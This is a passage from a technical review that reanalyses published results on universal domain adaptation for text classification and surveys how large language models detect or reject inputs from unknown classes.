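CMU's threshold carried over better, since it flagged at least some unknown inputs in every setting. Its rescaling may have helped. If it sets the lowest entropy in a group of texts to 0 and the highest to 1, even a very confident model produces a spread of values. But the most uncertain text then gets an entropy of 1 even if every text in the group is transferable.

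OVANet and UniOT have no threshold of this kind, but they still depend on numbers chosen for images. Saito and Saenko chose OVANet's λ = 0.1 based on results from one pair of image domains and kept it for all their other experiments. UniOT's cut-off adjusts to the data, but its adaptive filling uses a fixed similarity of 0.7. If an encoder gives most texts vectors that point in roughly the same direction, nearly all the texts may exceed this similarity, including those from new classes. UniOT would then add artificial negatives as if there were no unknown inputs, which lowers the cut-off and lets more unknown inputs through.

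UniOT also needs a value for K, the number of groups in the target. Chang and colleagues used values between 50 and 1,000, with higher ones for larger image collections. Kim and colleagues list the learning rates for each method but not the values they used for K or the similarity boundary, so it is unclear whether they adjusted these for text.

Developers cannot tune these numbers properly without target labels, but they can check for obvious failures. One check is to train without a few of the source classes and see whether the method flags them. For the news site, this could mean training without weddings and testing on wedding headlines from 2018. This check doesn't test how the method will handle new wording, but a method that flags none of the wedding headlines has a threshold or scoring problem.

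### Image methods since 2023

Recent image research has moved towards vision-language models, which learn from captioned images and put images and text in the same vector space. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, is the best-known example. A developer can encode a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a bicycle", and use the resulting vectors as anchors. They can then classify each image by its nearest anchor, without training on labelled images of bicycles.

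In 2023, Deng and Jia tested existing universal adaptation methods on stronger backbones, which they kept frozen. The better vectors greatly improved the model trained only on the source domain, but the adaptation methods generally failed to improve on that model.

Later methods make more use of the link between images and words. *Target Semantics Clustering* (2025) searches a vocabulary for a set of words that describes the target images well, then keeps those words fixed as anchors while it trains the encoders. Because the words come from outside both domains, the anchors don't depend on how the source images look, whereas prototypes learned from those images would.

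*Training-Free Label Space Alignment* (2025) leaves the image encoder unchanged and adapts the list of classes. It works roughly like this:

1. Ask a model that can describe images to suggest names for what the target images contain.
2. Compare these names with the source labels, and remove noise and near-duplicates such as synonyms.
3. Encode the source labels and the remaining new names, and use them together as one classifier.

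If the name nearest to an image is not one of the source classes, the method can reject the image as unknown and suggest what it shows.

In 2026, Li, Pu and colleagues used joint distribution alignment, which matches vectors and labels together, so that target images the model classifies as bicycles move towards source images of bicycles. The method has to predict the target labels first and then improve its predictions. DANN's discriminator receives no class labels, so it can bring the domains together while mixing up their classes.

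All these steps have a possible counterpart for text:

| Step on images | Counterpart for headlines | Closest test on text covered so far |
|---|---|---|
| Use class names as anchors | Encode section names and find the nearest one | AdSPT, which predicts label words but only for known classes |
| Suggest and merge class names | Have a language model name new topics and remove synonyms of old sections | None |
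| Guess labels, align and repeat | Label new headlines, train on them and repeat | Chuang and colleagues' self-training, with fixed classes |

Class names should be easy to use, since headlines and section names are both text, but their shared vocabulary can be misleading. A headline about quarantined cruise passengers may lie close to the name "travel" because of the word "cruise", regardless of its subject. An image anchor doesn't have this problem, because a photograph doesn't normally contain the name of its class.

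Merging names would be useful for archives such as *HuffPost*, where "Arts" and "Culture & Arts" are separate labels. A language model might detect the overlap, while UniOT uses only the headlines' vectors. But the method would still need a rule for deciding whether a name like "elections" belongs to politics or is a new section.

Kim and colleagues' comparison on text includes no adaptation method published after 2022, so it cannot show whether any of these newer image methods would do better than UniOT on headlines.

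## What the experiments on text show

Kim and colleagues published their comparison in December 2023. In each of the eight settings, they trained the seven methods described above and an unadapted BERT, which learns only from the source labels. They repeated each experiment four times and averaged the results. All the methods used BERT, an encoder from 2018, so the scores don't measure how well current systems would do.

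The table gives the average H-scores. UniOT and OVANet use their own rules for rejecting inputs, and the other three use the maximum softmax probability with the 95% rule. The last row is the plain average of the eight settings.

| Setting | UniOT | OVANet | UDALM | AdSPT | Unadapted BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HuffPost* 2013 | 59.14 | 35.64 | 55.15 | 65.38 | 59.64 |
| *HuffPost* 2014 | 45.23 | 38.56 | 36.14 | 42.93 | 39.75 |
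| *HuffPost* 2015 | 39.82 | 39.21 | 35.56 | 40.78 | 40.30 |
| *HuffPost* 2016 | 44.60 | 38.03 | 39.28 | 42.55 | 43.53 |
| *HuffPost* 2017 | 44.36 | 40.46 | 37.08 | 41.36 | 43.64 |
| CLINC-150 | 69.88 | 45.45 | 71.28 | 7.55 | 67.82 |
| MASSIVE | 56.52 | 47.12 | 39.28 | 45.32 | 41.79 |
| Amazon | 49.90 | 43.38 | 22.85 | 27.12 | 19.70 |
| Average | 51.18 | 40.98 | 42.08 | 39.12 | 44.52 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that universal methods designed for images transfer to text. They also conclude that closed-set methods with a threshold do about as well as universal methods in easier settings, but that universal methods do better in harder ones. Results for unadapted BERT appear only in the appendix. Its average is higher than that of every adaptation method in the table except UniOT, although AdSPT's would be higher than BERT's if CLINC-150 were excluded.

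### Which image methods transfer

UniOT is the best evidence for the first conclusion. It beats unadapted BERT by 30.2 points on Amazon and 14.7 on MASSIVE, far more than the variation between runs. On CLINC-150 the difference is 2.1 points, and on the five *HuffPost* years it ranges from −0.5 to 5.5. Only the largest of these, for 2014, exceeds the variation between runs, and only barely. Amazon and MASSIVE together account for 84% of UniOT's total advantage.

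The other three image methods do worse. OVANet beats unadapted BERT on Amazon and MASSIVE but loses in the other six settings, and CMU beats unadapted BERT only on Amazon. UAN has an H-score of 0 in every setting because it never flags an unknown input. Kim and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that universal methods don't always work as well on text as on images, and that training on the source alone sometimes beats adaptation.

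They blame UAN's failure on its fixed threshold. This is plausible for the 2013 headlines, since UAN put 73.58% of the transferable ones in the right section. But on MASSIVE it labelled only 13% of the transferable requests correctly. Even with a perfect detector for unknown requests, its H-score would have been 23, less than half of UniOT's, so its adaptation or training must also have gone wrong.

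UniOT's results on headlines are also poor in absolute terms. Given 100 transferable and 100 unknown headlines from 2017, it would put about 32 of the transferable ones in the right section and flag about 76 of the unknown ones. Unadapted BERT would classify about 33 correctly and flag about 66. Both models misfile or reject about two thirds of the transferable headlines, and the published figures don't separate the two kinds of error.

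### Comparing the scores with random rejection

An H-score of 20 or 40 is hard to interpret because the measure has no fixed chance level, unlike AUROC, where guessing gives 50%. One possible reference point is the score a model would get if it rejected texts at random.

On Amazon, unadapted BERT labelled 44.98% of the transferable reviews correctly and flagged 12.66% of the unknown ones. Thresholding cannot raise the first figure, because it only replaces labels with rejections, so BERT must have labelled at least 44.98% of the transferable reviews correctly without the threshold. If a developer removed the threshold and flagged 40% of all reviews at random, the model would correctly label at least 27% of the transferable reviews and flag 40% of the unknown ones, for an H-score of at least 32.2.

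This is higher than any score that unadapted BERT or a closed-set method reached on Amazon with any of the three scoring functions. Part of UniOT's 30-point lead on Amazon comes from a threshold that let nearly every unknown review through. But UniOT (49.90), OVANet (43.38) and CMU (41.48) all score well above 32.2, so they do separate new product types from old ones to some extent.

The same calculation makes all the methods look worse on the 2015 headlines. Before rejecting any headlines, OVANet classified at least 43.91% of the transferable ones correctly. Adding random rejection to its classifier would give a score of at least 31.8, and the five models in the table score between 35.56 and 40.78.

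### Does difficulty decide which approach wins?

Kim and colleagues base their second conclusion mainly on a comparison of UniOT and AdSPT, which they treat as the best representatives of the two approaches. AdSPT does better on the 2013 headlines, the two are close in the moderate settings, and UniOT does better on Amazon, MASSIVE and the 2017 headlines. On Amazon, UniOT flags 56 percentage points more of the unknown reviews than UDALM does. AdSPT fails on CLINC-150, which breaks the pattern if only UniOT and AdSPT are compared, but UDALM narrowly beats UniOT there.

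Comparing the *HuffPost* years is the cleanest test, because the source headlines and classes stay the same while both measures of difficulty tend to rise. The table gives differences in H-score.

| Target year | UniOT minus AdSPT | UniOT minus unadapted BERT | AdSPT minus unadapted BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | −6.2 | −0.5 | 5.7 |
| 2014 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 2015 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2016 | 2.1 | 1.1 | −1.0 |
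| 2017 | 3.0 | 0.7 | −2.3 |

UniOT improves relative to AdSPT over the years, as the second conclusion predicts, but its lead over unadapted BERT doesn't grow. The improvement is relative because AdSPT's own advantage over unadapted BERT shrinks every year and is gone by 2016. In these settings, greater difficulty seems to make one closed-set method less useful without making the universal method more useful. The differences are small, and AdSPT's H-score for 2017 has a standard deviation of 5 points, so even this pattern could be partly chance.

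### Changing the scoring function

The main results for the closed-set methods use the maximum softmax probability, but the appendix repeats the experiments with cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance. With cosine similarity, UDALM scores 64.67 on MASSIVE and 76.90 on CLINC-150, well above UniOT's 56.52 and 69.88. Unadapted BERT also improves on MASSIVE, from 41.79 to 56.44, almost the same as UniOT. UniOT's 14.7-point lead over BERT on MASSIVE, which seemed to show the value of universal adaptation, therefore disappears when BERT uses cosine similarity.

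For each setting, the next table compares UniOT with the best result from unadapted BERT, DANN, UDALM or AdSPT using any of the three scoring functions.

| Setting | Best result without a universal method | H-score | UniOT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HuffPost* 2013 | AdSPT, softmax | 65.38 | −6.2 |
| *HuffPost* 2014 | AdSPT, softmax | 42.93 | 2.3 |
| *HuffPost* 2015 | AdSPT, softmax | 40.78 | −1.0 |
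| *HuffPost* 2016 | Unadapted BERT, softmax | 43.53 | 1.1 |
| *HuffPost* 2017 | Unadapted BERT, softmax | 43.64 | 0.7 |
| CLINC-150 | UDALM, cosine | 76.90 | −7.0 |
| MASSIVE | UDALM, cosine | 64.67 | −8.2 |
| Amazon | DANN, cosine | 27.21 | 22.7 |

UniOT is ahead in four settings, but in three of them its lead is smaller than the standard deviation of its score. Amazon is the only setting where universal methods clearly do better, whichever scoring function the other methods use.

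This comparison picks the best scoring function for each setting from the target results, which a developer could not do without target labels. A fairer test fixes one function for all eight settings. With softmax, UniOT beats all four alternatives in five settings, and with cosine similarity it does so in six. Its average of 51.18 is also higher than that of any alternative with any single scoring function. Based on these results alone, UniOT is the best choice for a developer who must pick one method and scoring function in advance.

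Kim and colleagues' use of softmax is open to the same criticism, however, since they say they chose it because it performed best. The reply also leaves the conclusion about difficulty unsupported. With cosine similarity, closed-set methods beat UniOT on CLINC-150, an easy setting, and on MASSIVE, which has the largest domain gap in the benchmark. UniOT wins by 20 points on the 2013 headlines, the other easy setting. CLINC-150 and MASSIVE both consist of short requests to assistants, divided into domains by intent. The kind of text, or the way of dividing it, predicts these results better than difficulty does.

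A developer could try to choose a scoring function using only source data, by leaving some classes out of training and checking which function best flags examples from them. For an assistant, this would mean leaving out a few topics, and perhaps also a few intents within the remaining topics to imitate the change of domain. Kim and colleagues did not test whether this method would have picked cosine similarity for requests and softmax for headlines.

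### Better ranking or a different threshold?

Cosine similarity changes the results on requests and headlines in different ways:

| Model and setting | Common classes, softmax | Unknown inputs, softmax | Common classes, cosine | Unknown inputs, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDALM, MASSIVE | 38.33% | 41.29% | 65.22% | 64.25% |
| Unadapted BERT, *HuffPost* 2013 | 51.47% | 72.07% | 64.06% | 28.02% |

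On MASSIVE, both accuracies rise. Moving a threshold raises one accuracy and lowers the other, so cosine similarity must separate the two groups of requests better than softmax does. On the headlines, accuracy on common classes rises but accuracy on unknown inputs falls by 44 points. A more lenient threshold would have a similar effect, so cosine similarity may rank headlines about as well as softmax does, and the 95% rule may just put the threshold in a worse place. The AUROC of each scoring function would show whether this is so, but Kim and colleagues computed AUROC only for the Distinction Difficulty Score.

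Kim and colleagues tested the effect of the threshold by trying a range of values for the closed-set methods and comparing their H-scores with those of the universal methods. On CLINC-150 and the 2013 to 2016 headlines, closed-set methods could outperform universal ones with the right threshold. On the 2017 headlines, MASSIVE and Amazon, they report that universal methods scored higher at every threshold.

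The paper's other results limit this last finding. For 2017, it can hold only for UniOT, because AdSPT scores higher than OVANet at the standard threshold (41.36 against 40.46). For MASSIVE, it can hold only for softmax, because UDALM with cosine similarity beats UniOT by 8 points at the standard threshold. Of the three settings, only Amazon has no results in the appendix that contradict the finding, so the test is good evidence there that UniOT's advantage doesn't come only from a lucky threshold.

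The comparison is also uneven because Kim and colleagues varied the threshold only for the closed-set methods. Of the five models in the first table, OVANet has the highest accuracy on common classes in seven settings, but it flags only 25% to 42% of unknown inputs. A threshold stricter than 0.5 might have raised its H-score considerably, but choosing one by its results would again have required target labels.

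### AdSPT on CLINC-150

AdSPT's score of 7.55 on CLINC-150 is by far the lowest in the main results. The model flagged 98.69% of the unknown requests but labelled only 3.96% of the transferable ones correctly, so it must have rejected almost everything. Kim and colleagues suspect the threshold caused this, because thresholding is inherently unstable.

The variation between runs doesn't fit this explanation well. If the threshold had been unstable, the four runs on CLINC-150 should have differed a lot, as the runs on Amazon did, where AdSPT's accuracy on unknown inputs has a standard deviation of 26 points. On CLINC-150 the standard deviation is 0.36 points, so all four runs failed to about the same degree.

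AdSPT also fails on CLINC-150 with the other scoring functions. Its H-score is 11.57 with cosine similarity and 7.41 with Mahalanobis distance. The cosine threshold was so lenient that AdSPT flagged only 6.96% of the unknown requests, yet it labelled only 42.94% of the transferable ones correctly. With the same scoring function, unadapted BERT flagged 71.37% of the unknown requests and labelled 74.53% of the transferable ones correctly. AdSPT must either have learned the topics badly or have given many transferable requests lower scores than unknown ones. Kim and colleagues don't report its accuracy on the source, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

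AdSPT's H-scores on the same dataset are much higher, between 31.81 and 48.62, when the topics are divided differently. The failure is therefore specific to one split or its training settings, and doesn't show that prompts are unsuited to classifying requests.

### Results with other class splits

Those higher scores come from another experiment, in which Kim and colleagues split the classes of CLINC-150 and MASSIVE randomly instead of alphabetically. They made three random splits of each dataset, ran every method three times on each split, and used softmax for the methods that needed a score. The table also repeats the results for the alphabetical split.

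| Dataset and split | UniOT | OVANet | DANN | UDALM | AdSPT | Unadapted BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC-150, alphabetical | 69.88 | 45.45 | 54.90 | 71.28 | 7.55 | 67.82 |
| CLINC-150, random 1 | 50.94 | 41.77 | 47.91 | 49.17 | 31.81 | 44.59 |
| CLINC-150, random 2 | 61.66 | 35.89 | 53.23 | 55.04 | 48.62 | 48.08 |
| CLINC-150, random 3 | 56.51 | 29.15 | 60.42 | 52.42 | 46.20 | 52.25 |
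| MASSIVE, alphabetical | 56.52 | 47.12 | 31.77 | 39.28 | 45.32 | 41.79 |
| MASSIVE, random 1 | 62.07 | 63.91 | 47.16 | 55.52 | 45.41 | 51.68 |
| MASSIVE, random 2 | 55.11 | 54.31 | 31.39 | 42.34 | 38.61 | 46.68 |
| MASSIVE, random 3 | 63.59 | 39.85 | 45.21 | 51.15 | 46.95 | 51.56 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the methods compare in much the same way whatever the split. This is true of UniOT, which beats unadapted BERT by 4.3 to 13.6 points across all six random splits. These results support the first conclusion better than the main experiments on headlines do. However, they use only softmax, and UniOT lost its lead on the alphabetical splits of both datasets when cosine similarity was used.

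The ranking of the other methods is less stable. DANN scores lower than unadapted BERT in all eight main settings, but it beats BERT in every random split of CLINC-150 and has the highest score of any method in the third. On MASSIVE, OVANet comes first in one random split and scores almost 12 points below unadapted BERT in another. UDALM narrowly beats UniOT on the alphabetical split of CLINC-150 but loses to it on all three random ones, which weakens the evidence that closed-set methods do as well as universal ones in easy settings.

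The random splits also cast doubt on whether CLINC-150 is an easy dataset. On the alphabetical splits, unadapted BERT scores 26 points higher on CLINC-150 than on MASSIVE. On the random splits, it averages 48.3 on CLINC-150 and 50.0 on MASSIVE, so the difference disappears. The split determines which topics are unknown and which common topics a model has to recognise from new intents. Much of the apparent difference in difficulty between the two datasets therefore seems to come from splitting the topics alphabetically. The averages are rough because each dataset has only three random splits, but all three of BERT's CLINC-150 scores are at least 15 points below its alphabetical score.

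### Inconsistencies in the published figures

Some numbers in the paper are inconsistent. OVANet's H-score on the 2014 headlines is 36.02 in the main text and 38.56 in the appendix. The lower figure is identical to CMU's score for that year, so it is probably a copying error. UDALM's score for the same year is 34.14 in the main text and 36.14 in the appendix, and which is right is less clear. The first table above uses the appendix values, but the methods rank in the same order either way.

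On MASSIVE, AdSPT's two accuracies, H-score and three standard deviations are exactly the same with softmax as with cosine similarity. Two different scoring functions would almost never produce identical results, so one row is presumably a copy of the other, and AdSPT's real result with one of the functions is missing. This doesn't affect the comparison between UDALM and UniOT.

The results with Mahalanobis distance are more doubtful. On the 2013 headlines, DANN with this distance flagged only 1.50% of the unknown headlines and labelled just 18.55% of the transferable ones correctly. With cosine similarity, it flagged a similar 1.69% but labelled 58.92% correctly. If the predicted sections were the same in both cases, the Mahalanobis threshold must have rejected at least 40% of the transferable headlines while accepting almost every unknown one. Reversing such a threshold would give a useful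 detector, so it seems more likely that the code contained a mistake or also used the distance to choose the section. Until someone checks, the low scores (none is above 23.30) are weak evidence against Mahalanobis distance as a detector for text.

### Later use of the benchmark

No later paper seems to replicate these experiments or report results on the same eight settings. NLPExplorer, an index of research on language processing, lists no citations of the paper by Kim and colleagues. Such indexes are often incomplete or out of date, so this is only weak evidence that few researchers have used the benchmark. If few have, a lack of data or computing power is unlikely to be the reason, because Kim and colleagues released their data and report that the experiments take an hour on a single Tesla V100, a graphics processor from 2017.

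Related research has mostly continued on images or on only one half of the problem, either adapting or rejecting. The methods in *Training-Free Label Space Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* and *Target Semantics Clustering via Text Representations for Robust Universal Domain Adaptation* adapt to new domains and reject new classes, but they classify images. *Beyond the Known* uses a language model to reject texts from new classes, but it addresses the open-set task, which normally involves no change of domain.

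*Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026) covers the other half of the problem, adapting sentiment classifiers for text from one domain to another. It criticises earlier work for adapting a model while also fine-tuning its backbone, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the adaptation from that of other changes in the backbone. It keeps the backbone frozen instead. Its experiments add a contrastive loss, which usually pulls similar examples together and pushes others apart, to two alignment methods, DANN and one that reduces a statistical distance between the source and target vectors. Adding this loss made small backbones perform worse.

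The same criticism probably applies to the 2023 comparison. On the 2013 headlines, for example, Kim and colleagues trained UniOT with twice the learning rate of unadapted BERT, so training may have changed the two encoders by different amounts. Running UniOT and the unadapted baseline on the same frozen vectors would show how much of the 30.2-point lead on Amazon comes from the matching itself.

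## Large language models and inputs outside their task

A large language model has billions of parameters, is trained to predict text from much of the public web, and can follow written instructions. The news site's developers can use one to sort headlines without any labelled headlines from 2018. They write a prompt, an instruction containing the four section names and the headline, and the model outputs a section name. The 2023 results of Kim and colleagues all come from BERT, a far smaller model that does need such labels, so it is fair to ask whether universal adaptation is still a problem.

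### The argument that pretraining makes the problem obsolete

The case for calling it obsolete has five steps:

1. A classifier fails on a new domain because its training data contained little text of that kind.
2. Pretraining on the web covers nearly every domain, style and topic. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* even defines foundation models partly by their massive and diverse training data.
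3. Few texts are therefore unfamiliar to such a model. A model trained in 2025 has met empty stadiums and field hospitals many times.
4. A model that understands a text can tell from the name of a class whether the text belongs to it.
5. Developers therefore need neither adaptation to the target domain nor a separate detector.

Some evidence supports the steps about domains. A large model without adaptation beat a fully supervised BERT-large on Chuang and colleagues' vaccination tweets. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) cite earlier work in which pretrained models detected unknown inputs almost perfectly when the inputs came from an entirely different domain.

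The argument is weaker on new classes, because the developers' list of classes still determines which inputs are unknown. A model that has seen a million articles about COVID-19 should still answer "unknown" if the site has no section for them. Broad pretraining even removes one sign of a new class, because the topic no longer differs from the training data. A defender of the argument can reply that the model can compare the headline with the list in the prompt. Experiments are needed to test whether models do this reliably.

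Thomas and colleagues found that models also predict text less well the longer after their training data it was written. Models may fail to detect that they lack the newer information. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline questions they cannot properly answer, including some about events after their training. On those questions, models that answered more accurately tended to be worse at declining.

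Finally, developers often cannot check whether a text is out of distribution (OOD) for a model, because its maker hasn't disclosed the training data. Hofmann and colleagues list this among the obstacles to applying OOD detection to large language models, and add that training in several phases makes it unclear which distribution counts as familiar. Developers can avoid these problems by comparing new texts with their own source data instead of with everything the model was trained on. This gives them a definition they can test, but they need a source dataset again.

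### Asking for "unknown" in the prompt

The simplest way to let a language model reject inputs is to add "unknown" to the list of answers. Sali and Toraman did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on six datasets of requests to assistants. They held out half of the intents in each dataset, which changed the classes but not the domain. GPT-4o had to choose either one of the remaining intents or "fallback".

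They compared this with a small classifier that rejects a request when no intent has a probability of at least 0.9. They also tried a hybrid in which the small classifier proposes an intent and GPT-4o confirms or rejects it. The table shows results on CLINC-150 and on BANKING77, a set of bank customers' requests with 77 intents. Recall is the percentage of unknown requests that the system flags.

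| Method | CLINC-150, F1 on known intents | CLINC-150, recall on unknown | BANKING77, F1 on known intents | BANKING77, recall on unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier with threshold | 95.9 | 56.0 | 92.7 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o, intent names only | 88.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o, ten examples per intent | 94.8 | 87.1 | 90.6 | 54.9 |
| Hybrid, balanced prompt | 95.8 | 96.8 | 93.0 | 62.7 |
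| Hybrid, sceptical prompt | 90.5 | 99.4 | 89.7 | 84.0 |

GPT-4o caught far more unknown requests than the small classifier on both datasets, though not on all six. It still missed at least a third of the unknown requests in BANKING77 when it worked alone. Adding examples improved its answers on the known banking intents but made it accept more of the unknown ones. The held-out intents are often closely related to the listed ones, and many would be transferable under Kim and colleagues' topic labels.

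The last two rows differ only in prompt wording. The sceptical version raised recall on BANKING77 by 21 points and lowered F1 on known intents by about three points. Prompt wording thus acts as a threshold and has the same drawback, since finding the best wording requires labelled unknown requests.

*Prompting for the Unknown* (Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt, 2026) compares two kinds of prompt on three intent datasets, where again only the classes change. An implicit prompt asks for the class and adds "If unsure, answer unknown". An explicit prompt asks whether the request is an outlier, so another prompt has to choose the class. With a fifth of the classes held out, four open models caught more unknown requests with the explicit prompt than with the implicit one, but a larger share of the requests they flagged were false alarms.

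They also compared the models' mistakes with those of conventional classifiers trained on a few examples per class. On known classes, the two groups often failed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.50. On unknown classes, the correlation was only 0.14. This suggests that combining the two could catch requests that one of them misses, and the results of Sali and Toraman's hybrid fit this.

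The choice of model matters as much as the wording of the prompt. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (October 2026) gave four open models a list of sixteen document categories and documents that belonged to none of them. Across three prompts, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3 32B rejected between 37.2% and 64.2% of the documents, while Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 7B rejected between 3.1% and 20.1%. The test changes the classes and possibly other features of the documents. It has no figure for false rejections, so a model that rejected every document would score 100%.

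### When "unknown" is the wrong answer

False rejections matter because offering an "Unknown" option can itself lead a model to abstain on questions it could answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) retested models without that option on items where they had chosen it. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When prompted to explain why they had abstained, they gave the item being unanswerable as the reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases.

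The paper concludes that the abstentions reflect a bias and not an inability, but an accuracy of 66% only partly supports this. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so 66% accuracy means k = 32%. About two thirds of the abstentions could therefore have been justified. Even if only the other third were unjustified, the news site would still send many sport headlines to an editor unnecessarily.

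More reasoning doesn't reliably correct either mistake. AbstentionBench found that training models to reason made them worse at declining questions, even as their answers improved. It also found that larger models were not clearly better at declining, but that a carefully written system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's questions) helped. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) argues that reasoning models can often detect that a question has no answer but give one anyway, and proposes a two-stage method that makes them abstain more often.

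Neither paper tests universal adaptation. An unanswerable question differs from a clear headline about an unlisted topic, and the headline may be easier to recognise. The models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 could do better at both tasks.

### Comparing two likelihoods

Developers who can read a model's probabilities can flag texts with a low probability p(x) without prompting the model to assess them. However, rare names and unusual phrasing also lower p(x) for texts from old classes.

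A likelihood ratio corrects for this by using two models, the original base model and a copy fine-tuned on the source texts:

s(x) = log p_tuned(x) − log p_base(x)

The score is high when fine-tuning on the source has made a text much more probable. Here are invented values for three headlines from 2020:

| Headline | log p_tuned | log p_base | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match report in ordinary wording | −30 | −36 | 6 |
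| Match report with an unfamiliar player's name | −45 | −51 | 6 |
| New infection figures | −34 | −35 | 1 |

Used alone, the fine-tuned model assigns the lowest probability to the text about the unfamiliar player. Dividing by the base model's probability cancels the effect of the rare name, which lowers both probabilities equally, so the infection figures get the lowest score. The base model's probability stands in for p(x | other), which a model of the familiar data cannot supply by itself.

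Zhang and colleagues proposed this use of a base model and its fine-tuned copy in 2024. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, object that running two models takes a lot of computation and that the method assumes the base model covers every kind of anomaly. Another weakness is that fine-tuning on headlines makes all headlines more probable, including those about new topics in the same house style. The ratio then measures whether a text looks like the source, so it does not separate a change of domain from a change of classes.

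Perplexity without a base model did poorly in Hofmann and colleagues' tests on summaries. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar texts, it also accepted an average of 63% of unfamiliar ones. On translation, it accepted 77% of unfamiliar texts by the same measure, but still did better than the older distance-based detectors. The researchers' explanation is that a model can be uncertain what to write even for a familiar article, because an article has many good summaries, whereas a sentence has few good translations.

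### Measuring distances inside the model

Large language models also produce a vector for every token they read, so researchers can use the same distance scores as with BERT. In 2023, Bo Liu and colleagues studied how well large language models detect OOD inputs. According to Ganguly and colleagues, Liu's team found that the vectors of large models spread out evenly, while those of earlier models crowd into a narrow cone, and that the even spread makes simple distances effective.

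Fine-tuning can reduce this advantage. Ganguly and colleagues cite 2023 work by Uppaal and colleagues in which pretrained models grouped each domain's texts into one clean cluster. Training on a task split these clusters, and unfamiliar texts could fall into the gaps between the pieces. A developer who fine-tunes a model to sort headlines may therefore want to keep the original model for detecting unfamiliar texts.

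AP-OOD, Hofmann and colleagues' detector from February 2026, tackles the loss of information when a detector averages the token vectors of a text. It learns several directions wⱼ from familiar texts. For each direction it forms a weighted average of the token vectors zₛ, in which tokens that point along wⱼ count for more:

z̄ⱼ = Σₛ aₛ zₛ, where aₛ = exp(β wⱼ · zₛ) / Σₜ exp(β wⱼ · zₜ)

It computes μⱼ in the same way from the tokens of all familiar texts together, and the squared distance is

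d² = Σⱼ (wⱼ · z̄ⱼ − wⱼ · μⱼ)²

With β = 0, all tokens have equal weight, and the formula can reproduce the Mahalanobis distance. A larger β can separate texts that have the same ordinary average. Suppose the earlier toy example has one direction, w = (1, 1), and β = 1. In a familiar text with tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the first token gets 98% of the weight, so w · z̄ is about 1.93, the same as w · μ, and the distance d is zero. In an unfamiliar text with tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), each token gets half the weight, so w · z̄ is zero and d² is about 3.7.

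The main experiment used a model trained to summarise BBC articles. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar texts that each detector, using the input vectors, accepted at the 95% threshold. Deep SVDD, the best of the older methods here, trains a network to map familiar texts close to one point.

| Unfamiliar texts | Mahalanobis | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 92.2% | 74.2% | 12.9% |
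| Articles from 38 other publications | 64.0% | 36.1% | 5.8% |
| Reddit posts | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Casual dialogues | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Average | 39.7% | 27.8% | 4.7% |

On translation the improvement was small. The best version of AP-OOD still accepted 70% of unfamiliar sentences.

These tests change the domain and have no list of classes. AP-OOD's largest gain is on CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are news, like the BBC's. A universal method for sorting news would have to accept them, so a detector this sensitive to the publisher could reject texts that the method should adapt to. Rejection makes more sense for a summariser that cannot adapt. Hofmann and colleagues mention one trained on BBC articles that often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

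The summariser is also much smaller and more specialised than a chatbot. Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model that generates text the way current chatbots do, but that model had only 160 million parameters.

### Training with changing lists of classes

UnLLM, the method of *Beyond the Known*, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, builds rejection into training. Each training prompt contains only some of the known classes, and the correct answer is "unknown" when the text's own class is missing:

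| Section names in the prompt | Correct answer for a football headline |
|---|---|
| Sport, travel | Sport |
| Politics, weddings | Unknown |
| Politics, sport | Sport |
| Travel, weddings | Unknown |

With four sections and two names per prompt, a headline's own section is missing half the time. The model has to check the headline against the list, because memorising that football means sport is not enough. The obsolescence argument depends on models already having this skill. UnLLM also adjusts the model's internal vectors, output scores and final decision to account for the unknown answer, and it reportedly outperformed the best earlier methods on six benchmarks.

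The training examples of "unknown" all come from old classes, so the method assumes that checking a text against a list of classes works equally well for new topics. That seems plausible, since the comparison is the same. However, the tests change the classes but not the domain, so they don't show whether UnLLM would accept sport headlines in new wording. The method also requires labelled source texts and a trainable model.

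Another approach is to generate examples of new classes. *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning* (2022) used a language model to write these examples and trained a classifier to be less confident on them. *Unveiling the Unknown* (2026) generates training examples in a similar way for entity typing, the task of deciding what kind of thing a name refers to. Ganguly and colleagues object that such methods require someone to anticipate the unfamiliar inputs. A language model from 2018 could have generated headlines about a new sport or tax, but probably not headlines that used the vocabulary of lockdowns.

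### Naming the new classes

*MOSLD-Bench* (Costache, Dragomir and colleagues, January 2026) requires models to discover and learn new classes, not just reject texts that belong to them. It contains 960,438 texts, mostly news, in 12 languages. In each language, four classes have labelled training texts. Three successive test sets each add two to four new classes, bringing the total to between 10 and 14. Methods may use the unlabelled test texts, as in universal adaptation. The source of the texts stays the same as classes are added, apart from some mixing of sources in Romanian.

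Their own method repeats four steps at each stage:

1. Compute an energy score for every text, E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ), and treat the 15% with the highest energy as outliers.
2. Group the outliers into clusters.
3. Extract ten keywords for each cluster and turn them into a vector that represents it.
4. Keep the 40% of texts in each cluster that lie closest to this vector, and retrain the classifier with the clusters as new classes.

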